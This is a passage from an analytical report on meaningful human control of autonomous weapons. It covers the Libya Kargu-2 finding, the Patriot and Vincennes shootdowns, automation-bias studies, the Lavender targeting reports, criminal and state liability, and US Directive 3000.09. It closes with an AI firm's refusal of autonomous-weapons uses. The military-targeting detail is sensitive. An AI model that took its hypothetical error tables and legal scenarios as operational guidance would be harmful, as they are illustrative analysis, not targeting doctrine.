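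Later reports are consistent with this but do not establish how often drones select targets alone. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance may mean only navigating without satellites, so the attack does not prove that the drones chose their targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. The ICRC's "almost all" may still be accurate for all weapons in service, but it is becoming a weaker basis for predicting how armies will use future weapons, because one of the main reasons to buy them is that they can operate without a radio link.

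### What the UN panel found in Libya

Journalists had announced the first autonomous killing once before. In March 2020, forces allied with Libya's internationally recognized government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. In one paragraph of a 548-page report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that retreating fighters and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target.

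The panel asserted that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. It did not establish that any drone attacked without a connection, or killed anyone while doing so. Rešlová's teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the passage with a 2021 analysis by James Vincent of the technology site The Verge. An operator can fly the Kargu-2 drone by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drone used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

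Kallenborn also noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether software or a person is choosing its target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine computers from the wreckage. Without such wreckage or the operator's records, nobody outside the unit can tell whether a human approved a strike, supervised it or did neither.

### Three shootdowns by air-defence crews

Inquiries into older accidents give much more detail about how people operated the weapons. The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can either launch only when its crew orders it to or fire automatically unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

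The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait early on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew launched a missile, which makes this a case of approval, and both men in the Tornado died. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because their communications equipment was still in transit. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The board also noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

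On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot operators had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battalion had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado. When the screens showed an incoming missile, officers ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently thinking that this would only prepare them to shoot. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. A short-range ballistic missile arrives within minutes of launch, so the officers had little time to question the track.

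A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon on these failures in 2005, described the Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more oversight of the system's major actions. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks on areas the Patriots defended. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile attack, even a tiny rate of false alarms could produce as many false targets as real ones.

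In the USS Vincennes accident of 3 July 1988, the crew believed that an Iranian airliner was descending, while the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus left Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but people had to decide to fire and carry out the launch steps. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that Aegis had also recorded a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported one linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat. The cruiser's two missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

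Fogarty's report attributed the misreading to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack. More trust in the machine would have helped here, but more doubt would have helped the Tornado, so a general instruction to "trust the system less" is bad advice. Operators need to know when the system tends to be wrong and have a second source of information to check it against.

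Bode and Watts consider such accidents symptoms of how air defence has developed. Their *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems, along with several mistaken shootdowns. They argue that automation has left operators with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex, because the machine does nearly everything and a person must then judge within moments whether it was right. In their view, operators need to understand how the system selects targets and the situation around it, and have the time and confidence to question its output. Many crews lack one or more of these. Bode and Watts warn that governments may come to accept this diminished role as the normal meaning of human control.

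Militaries investigate shootdowns, but they rarely publish cases in which an operator noticed a false track and held fire. Legal scholars can therefore learn from accidents how supervision fails, but not how often. Laboratory experiments can measure that rate, though the volunteers face none of the danger.

### Experiments on trust in machines

In a classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges, which were always accurate. Half the students also had an automated aid that usually, but not always, alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time even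 though the gauges contradicted it. Missing an event is the main danger for a supervisor, who has to notice problems without a prompt, while following a wrong instruction resembles approving a bad recommendation.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and the excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People also gave more weight to an adviser, human or machine, when told it was highly competent. These findings offer some support for training, but they suggest that a short introductory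 course could lead operators to rely on AI too readily. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect among air-defence crews remains unknown.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested decisions to kill more directly than earlier experiments had. Across two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies, then saw one of the images again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could reconsider. The robot's opinions were random, yet people reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The speed of the images gave people reason to doubt themselves, which probably increased the effect,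 but an operator with a blurred picture and limited time has similar reasons for doubt.

Wider research covers medicine, business and other fields. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, a human and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combining the two tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone and to improve it when the person was.

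The same review found that people with AI help did considerably better than people without it, by about 0.64 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence for using the software than for relying on a person to correct it. Average accuracy is an imperfect measure for weapons, because some errors are much worse than others. A commander might reasonably accept an approver who wrongly rejects five tanks but prevents one strike on a school bus, even though that approver causes more errors than they prevent.

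Improving the software may make supervision harder. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor whose weapon is nearly always right must also watch for something rare, a mistake after long periods of correct behaviour.

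### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known wartime example of hurried approval is the use of Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press reports, analysed surveillance data on people in Gaza and marked those it rated as likely militants. Lavender recommends targets but cannot fire, so it is decision-support software, not a weapon. Its use still provides evidence about approval, because a person had to accept a name before anyone could attack.

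Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, describes the process based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Early in the war, the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90% of the identifications correct. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks. This check would reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had mistaken a male relative, a policeman or a neighbour with a fighter's old phone for a militant.

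The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. They told the Guardian that they do not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officers under pressure can reduce a required independent examination to a glance. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the records, so the 20-second figure is credible testimony rather than a measured average. Other steps, such as locating the person and estimating civilian harm, came between the approval of a name and a strike.

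### How many errors does review remove?

A simple calculation shows why the quality of review matters. The figures are hypothetical and are not estimates for Gaza or anywhere else. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong, and reviewers approve all 90 correct ones. If they catch 30% of the errors, seven wrongful strikes remain. If they catch 80%, two remain. The table adds two variations.

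| Case | Wrong proposals | Errors caught | Wrongful strikes left | Share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, no review | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 targets, reviewers catch 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 100 targets, reviewers catch 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 targets, reviewers catch 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 100 targets, better software, reviewers catch 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.6% |

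Careful reviewers who check 1,000 targets let through more wrongful strikes than careless reviewers who check 100. If software lets an army attack ten times as many targets, more people may be killed by mistake even when review is good. In the last row, engineers have halved the software's errors, but reviewers have come to trust it and now catch only 30% of those that remain. More wrongful strikes get through than with the old software and attentive reviewers.

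Careful review also takes longer. One person can review 100 targets in 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, but needs nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. A commander who wants the higher catch rate must therefore assign many more reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

The result also depends on whether reviewers supervise strikes, with the power to stop them, or approve them in advance. Suppose jamming cuts the link during a quarter of the attacks. Supervisors who catch 80% of the errors they can see would then catch only 60% of all errors, leaving four wrongful strikes instead of two. If each target needs approval, the same jamming blocks a quarter of the strikes. On average, 1.5 wrongful strikes remain, but the army also loses 22 or 23 attacks on lawful targets. That loss may make commanders in a heavily jammed war reluctant to wait for approval.

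### Can better training, screens and time restore control?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures have remedies. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the wrong training and poor communications, and the operators in 2003 followed procedures that the task force later wanted to change. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, although armies tend to assume the opposite. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found is consistent with this, provided the training teaches operators how the software fails.

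Changing what the screen shows can also help, though the obvious changes may help less than expected. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested 199 people who made choices about food with help from a simulated AI system. Designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them choose before they saw the advice, prevented blind agreement better than simply showing an explanation with the recommendation, but participants liked them less. For weapons, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the operator the scene and has them identify what is there before it displays the software's answer. This design preserves the operator's own judgment, but it takes time that a ship's crew does not have during a missile attack.

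Slowing the tempo therefore helps mainly with planned strikes and offensive searches, and even there it does not guarantee a good decision. On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Humans chose the target and watched it on video, but the extra hours gave them more footage to interpret in line with what they already believed. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the laws of war and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

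Such cases support the other half of the reply, that critics should compare supervised machines with unaided people rather than with perfection. If soldiers working alone would wrongly strike 15 targets out of 100, a system that wrongly strikes seven, even after poor human review, still saves lives. The comparison is fair, but armies seldom publish the figures required to make it, and the targets in both groups would have to be similarly difficult.

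Armies could measure at least part of how well human supervisors and approvers keep control. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert and record how many they miss. A military headquarters could similarly plant false targets among the software's proposals, provided that a reliable block prevented any strike on them. It could then calculate what share reviewers rejected when they had 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes for each proposal. Testing supervisors of live weapons is more dangerous, so data on them would have to come from simulators, where people may behave differently because they know nobody will die.

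## Who is legally responsible when an overseen weapon strikes unlawfully?

Even well-trained supervisors and approvers will fail to stop some unlawful strikes. Many scholars therefore judge oversight partly by whether it leaves someone a court can fairly hold responsible. In Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Marta Bo, an expert on international criminal law, argues that any theory of meaningful human control must keep criminal convictions possible. The people in control must be able to foresee and influence the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the Nuremberg Tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and argue that only criminal trials of individuals can condemn such acts on behalf of the international community.

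Human oversight can fail to assign responsibility properly for an unlawful strike. Nobody may be guilty, or someone may be blamed for a strike they could not have prevented.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Machines that learn from their surroundings will make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users can foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

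1. An army fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets, or if its choices result from what it learned later.
3. The commander is not responsible if the commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
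5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground does not choose which child it bites, but is plainly to blame for letting it loose. Sparrow replied that an officer might accept such a risk, but that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. This reply fits a machine that learns new ways to select targets, but is weak for the Harpy, which dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored one.

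### Intent, knowledge and the person who approves a target

Lawyers usually analyze the gap under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined it, and national courts may apply different rules. The Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Corn (2024), in *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability*, notes that the Statute almost always defines crimes of this kind by the attacker's conduct rather than the result, so civilian deaths alone do not prove a crime.

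Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the person must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who orders a strike on a house may want to kill the family inside, may be practically certain that only a family lives there, may realize that this is a serious possibility and strike anyway, or may never think to check. The ICC reads Article 30 to cover the first two states of mind but not the third, recklessness. The court reaffirmed that exclusion in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). The fourth is negligence, which is generally not enough for a war crime under any of these rules.

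Additional Protocol I makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a serious crime if the attack causes death or serious injury. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that the ICRC, in its commentary, interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, and that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the same interpretation.

A person who approves a target clearly acts, because the weapon does not strike without that approval. But if the software labels a bus as a troop carrier and the approver believes it, the approver intends to hit a troop carrier. That mistake rules out the necessary intent, even if the approver looked at the picture for only two seconds. An approver who had watched children board the bus could not use this defence.

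Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) examines this problem for semi-autonomous weapons and software that supports targeting decisions. Neither the Statute nor the Protocol defines a separate war crime of attacking indiscriminately, so courts have treated such attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo argues that the crime of attacking civilians should cover people who knowingly accept the risk of killing them, because that would better reflect what is wrong with their conduct. Even this change would often not be enough, because working with the machine affects what people notice and understand. An approver who trusts the software completely may never become aware of a risk, and so cannot consciously accept it. Automation bias can therefore reduce the chance of a conviction, as well as making a wrongful strike more likely.

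### The supervisor who does nothing

A supervisor's guilt raises a further problem, because the supervisor does nothing at the moment the strike goes ahead. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the treaties describe these crimes as positive acts, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack. Failing to verify a target or suspend an attack breaches the duty to take precautions, but neither the Protocol nor the Statute makes that breach a crime in itself.

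Most national legal systems allow convictions for crimes committed by omission. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of someone who could easily save a drowning person but chooses not to. A lifeguard is a better comparison than a passer-by, because the doctrine depends on a legal duty to act. The supervisor of a weapon arguably has one, since the duty to suspend an unlawful attack applies to those carrying it out as well as to planners. A supervisor whose job is to stop unlawful strikes looks much more like the lifeguard, even though watching a weapon may not count as carrying out its attack.

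The supervisor must also have been able to stop the strike, and the applicable law must treat failing to stop it as equivalent to an act. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress serious breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. Liability for omissions also seems limited to crimes defined by their result, which fits the Protocol's crimes better than the Statute's.

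This makes the weapon's default legally important. Suppose two operators recognize a bus full of civilians and want the weapon to destroy it. The operator who must approve the target has to press a button, and therefore clearly directs the attack. The operator who supervises the weapon, which will attack unless stopped, can just wait, and a defence lawyer can argue that the Statute does not cover waiting. Prosecutors might point to the supervisor's earlier decision to activate the weapon, but the supervisor did not yet know about the bus.

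In a later article, *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that the ability to supervise and stop a weapon is a precondition for criminal responsibility in at least some situations, and that states should adopt a treaty obligation to preserve that ability. The proposal would secure the supervisor's ability to act, but it would not settle whether the Rome Statute punishes omissions.

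### Does the commander who activated the weapon remain responsible?

A common reply to Sparrow is that somebody always chose to use the weapon. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the user always performs the physical act of the crime, even when the weapon fails and hits an unintended target. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the philosopher Susanne Burri adds that a conscientious commander will deploy the weapon only where it can reliably identify conditions that make killing permissible. A commander who deploys it elsewhere is responsible for the resulting harm.

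The reply is convincing about who acted, but guilt still depends on what the commander knew. A commander who sends a weapon to search a busy bus route, knowing that it cannot distinguish buses from troop carriers, is practically certain that it will hit civilians. Even the ICC's strict standard could cover that decision. But if a commander studied every test and chose a quiet area, and the weapon then failed in a way nobody had seen before, a conviction would punish the commander for bad luck.

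Recklessness lies between these cases. Coco imagines a general who knows that a weapon has previously mistaken civilians for fighters, dismisses the warnings under pressure for results, and lets it operate independently in a city. The weapon destroys a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general could be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, but probably not under the ICC's, because the general foresaw that an error was possible, not that it was practically certain.

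The ICC standard also gives odd results when a commander uses a weapon many times. If each launch carries an independent 3% chance of striking a civilian vehicle, no single launch makes such a strike practically certain. Over 100 launches, the chance of at least one is about 95%, and over 200 it is 99.8%. A commander who orders the whole series can be almost sure that civilians will die, though not in which launch. Not every such series should count as a crime, since any long bombing campaign will include some mistakes. But judging each launch separately ignores the most important thing the commander knows, which is that the series as a whole will almost certainly kill civilians.

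Burri's reply therefore describes moral responsibility better than liability before the ICC. One remedy is to make recklessness sufficient for liability. Coco also discusses proposals to punish negligence or to impose strict liability, which requires no fault. Recklessness seems the better threshold, because a reckless commander has at least noticed the danger and decided to run the risk.

Learning systems complicate prosecution even when the user has criminal aims. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, points out that their unpredictability makes it harder to prove what the user knew would happen. A user who hopes that an erratic weapon will kill civilians could argue that they did not know it would.

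Heller objects that human soldiers already leave the same gap in responsibility. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, so autonomous weapons are worse only if they make the gap larger. The mistaken Kabul drone strike of 2021 supports this point, because humans chose the target and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Targeting already spreads decisions among so many people that each can blame someone else, and software adds programmers and those who label its training data. A flaw in one autonomous weapon also probably exists in every identical copy, so the weapons repeat their errors. This makes an initial error more dangerous, though commanders have less excuse if it happens again.

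The people who built the weapon may also be responsible, though programmers usually work in peacetime, and a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Their responsibility is clearer if they join the commander's plan. In one of Coco's examples, a data analyst hides the weapon's false alarms, an engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorizes the strike. If they share a criminal plan and each makes an essential contribution, a court could convict all three as joint perpetrators.

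### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. Prosecutors must show that the commander knew or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so some lawyers want to treat the weapon as the commander's subordinate.

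Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that commanders control autonomous weapons much as they control soldiers, by directing them, restricting them or withdrawing them from battle. They also argue that a commander can be responsible for the acts of a soldier whom a court would excuse, for instance because of a mental disorder. A commander should therefore not escape responsibility because a machine cannot form a guilty intent.

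In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) rejects both arguments. Commanders direct and withdraw every kind of weapon, including howitzers, but this does not make the weapons subordinates. Article 28 also assumes that the commander can discipline offenders or send them for prosecution, which is impossible with a machine. And an excuse is an exception for a particular human being, while no machine can ever have the guilty mind that these crimes require. Spadaro's view fits the Statute better, because otherwise a commander could be guilty under Article 28 of failing to prevent a "crime" that nobody had committed.

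Article 28 still applies to the commander's human subordinates, but only if one of them commits a crime. If a supervisor believed the software's output and so lacked intent, the commander is not responsible under Article 28 either, however careless the commander was. The article is more useful when a supervisor deliberately lets unlawful strikes proceed and the commander ignores the signs.

Spadaro argues that a weapon's first malfunction puts the operator and the commander on notice. If they continue to use the weapon unchanged, the operator may have the knowledge required for a crime, and the commander may have to withdraw the weapon until engineers fix it. This gives armies a reason to record and report every wrongful strike, although a commander who fears prosecution may prefer not to learn of such strikes.

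### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, identified the opposite danger to Sparrow's. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, people continued to hold pilots responsible for accidents even as automation took over more of the flying.

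One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew suddenly had to fly manually in confusing conditions. The pilots made serious errors, but they had had little practice for that moment because of the automation.

A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how the law can distribute blame. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was some basis for blaming the driver, since an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had designed a job that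 required a person to stay alert while a machine did nearly everything.

Elish's argument implies that adding a human supervisor to a weapon can weaken accountability. Wilson and colleagues cite a similar criticism by Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. An army could blame the operator who failed to press "stop" and avoid questions about why it bought the weapon, what testing it did, and who gave the operator so little time to act.

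Criminal law offers operators some protection, because courts cannot fairly blame people for what they could not avoid, and a war crime requires more than carelessness. Operators face a greater risk from military discipline, official inquiries and the press, which can blame them without proving intent. Sparrow and Elish can therefore both be right about the same strike if no court convicts anyone but the most junior person involved loses their career.

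### Eight seconds to stop a strike

Suppose a munition is searching the roads beside a town for troop carriers while a supervisor watches through its camera. The software wrongly marks a bus carrying twelve passengers as a troop carrier and starts an eight-second countdown to a strike. The supervisor does not stop the strike, and all twelve passengers die.

The supervisor has less than eight seconds to think. Suppose the video arrives one second late, the supervisor takes a second and a half to notice the alert and half a second to press the button, and the stop order takes one second to reach the munition. That leaves four seconds to decide whether a grey shape is a bus. If the supervisor was watching another munition and needs three seconds to understand the new picture, only one second remains.

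The supervisor's guilt depends on what happened in that time.

| What the supervisor did | Under the Rome Statute | Under Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the bus, could have stopped the strike and chose not to | Guilty mind, but lawyers dispute whether an omission is enough | Probably a crime, given a duty to intervene |
| Thought it might be a bus and took the risk | Probably no crime, because recklessness is not enough | Possibly a crime, because recklessness can be enough |
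| Believed the software | No crime | No crime |
| Was not paying attention | No war crime, though military discipline may apply | No war crime, though military discipline may apply |
| Recognized the bus but had no time left to stop the strike | No crime, because the supervisor could not prevent it | No crime, because the supervisor could not prevent it |

A prosecutor would have difficulty proving what the supervisor thought in those few seconds. Without a confession or a voice recording, a supervisor who took a risk would look much like one who believed the software was right. If the army had instead required the supervisor to approve the target, the same hesitation would have prevented the strike and saved the passengers.

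Investigators would do better to start with the commander who chose the eight-second countdown. The commander acted deliberately, probably had days to decide, and left written orders. Suppose simulator tests had shown that supervisors with eight seconds missed nine out of ten mistakes, and the commander knew buses used the road. The commander would then have taken a serious risk with the passengers' lives, which might be enough under the Protocol but probably not under the Statute. If the munition had already hit three buses that week and the commander changed nothing, the prosecution could argue much more convincingly that the commander knew what would happen.

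### State responsibility and war torts

The passengers' families may get more from a claim against the state. SIPRI (2022) describes state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as different but complementary. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches its international obligations, and it must then stop the breach and repair the harm. Gaeta argues that everything an army's autonomous weapon does is attributable to the state, including strikes its user did not intend.

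Holding the state responsible avoids many of the problems of a criminal trial. Nobody has to prove what the supervisor thought or decide which of fifty people made the decisive mistake. It would be enough to show that the army failed to take a feasible precaution, such as giving the supervisor thirty seconds when this would not have meant losing the target. But the state owes nothing under these rules if its forces did everything feasible and made an honest mistake. The families also usually depend on their own government to bring the claim, which is little use if that government launched the munition.

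The 1988 shooting down of the Iranian airliner shows the value and limits of claims between states. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families received money without anyone proving a crime, but they waited more than seven years and got no judgment on who was at fault.

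In 2016, Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. States would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof compares these violations to industrial accidents, which led courts to develop modern tort law because machines were injuring many people whom nobody had meant to hurt. Crootof later extended the proposal to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. The state would then have to pay compensation for the deaths on the bus even if the supervisor, the commander and the army had all obeyed the law.

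Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation cannot make up for a decline in criminal responsibility, because paying for damage is different from condemning and punishing a person. This is a good argument against replacing criminal trials with war torts, but not against having both. If the supervisor deliberately let the munition hit the bus, the state's payment should not end the criminal case.

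Liability could also encourage armies to buy safer weapons, but only if the payments are large enough. Under the 1996 settlement, the United States paid $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. Suppose better software would cost $40 million and prevent 20 wrongful deaths. At $300,000 per death, the army would save only $6 million in compensation. The software would pay for itself only if compensation exceeded $2 million per death. States would also have to agree to such a system, and those that expect to use autonomous weapons most would have the strongest financial reason to refuse.

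## What human oversight have governments agreed to require?

Trials and compensation come after a wrongful strike, but governments can also try to prevent one by requiring a minimum of human oversight before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. The main attempts are a US policy directive, international principles from 2019, and a set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026. All three call for human judgment or responsibility, but none requires a person to approve each target, and none is a treaty.

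### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, which the US deputy secretary of defense signed in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate rule requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

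The directive does not require a human to approve targets, because it has a category for weapons that select their own targets and permits them subject to review, and because "appropriate" human judgment has no fixed meaning. The United States told the UN that no single level of human judgment suits every context, and that "some functions might be better performed by a computer than a human being", as the Lieber Institute quotes it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, takes the phrase to mean broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sends a munition to search for any radar in an empty desert could therefore meet this standard by exercising judgment only at launch.

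Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces can field it, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that testing was realistic, that operators will have adequate training, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

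Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do operator-supervised weapons that target only objects, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. A frigate's anti-missile gun would be exempt, but a munition that searches a valley for radars would not. The reviewers approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone launches it, and know nothing about the houses in a particular valley, so whether a launch is lawful still depends on the commander.

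The directive comes closest to the moderate academic position that Schmitt and Thurnher defend, in which people make the legal judgments but may make them before launch. The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it gives civilians no right to sue. The update that the president ordered in June was due by 3 September 2026 and seems to be overdue.

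### Why the directive matters to AI companies

The directive's flexible wording became important in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

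OpenAI accepted a different arrangement. The contract language it published bars the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on those outside rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment and testing, but not a human decision about each target, so a weapon that passed the senior review could arguably select its own targets without breaching the clause. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a looser directive later would not weaken the clause.

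Anthropic's refusal would have set a firmer limit, but a private contract is an odd place to decide what oversight a war requires. A company can withdraw its conditions, a competitor can offer better terms, and the people the weapon might strike have no say. The dispute mainly shows that requiring a use to be lawful leaves much undecided when lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a human decision.

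### The eleven principles of 2019

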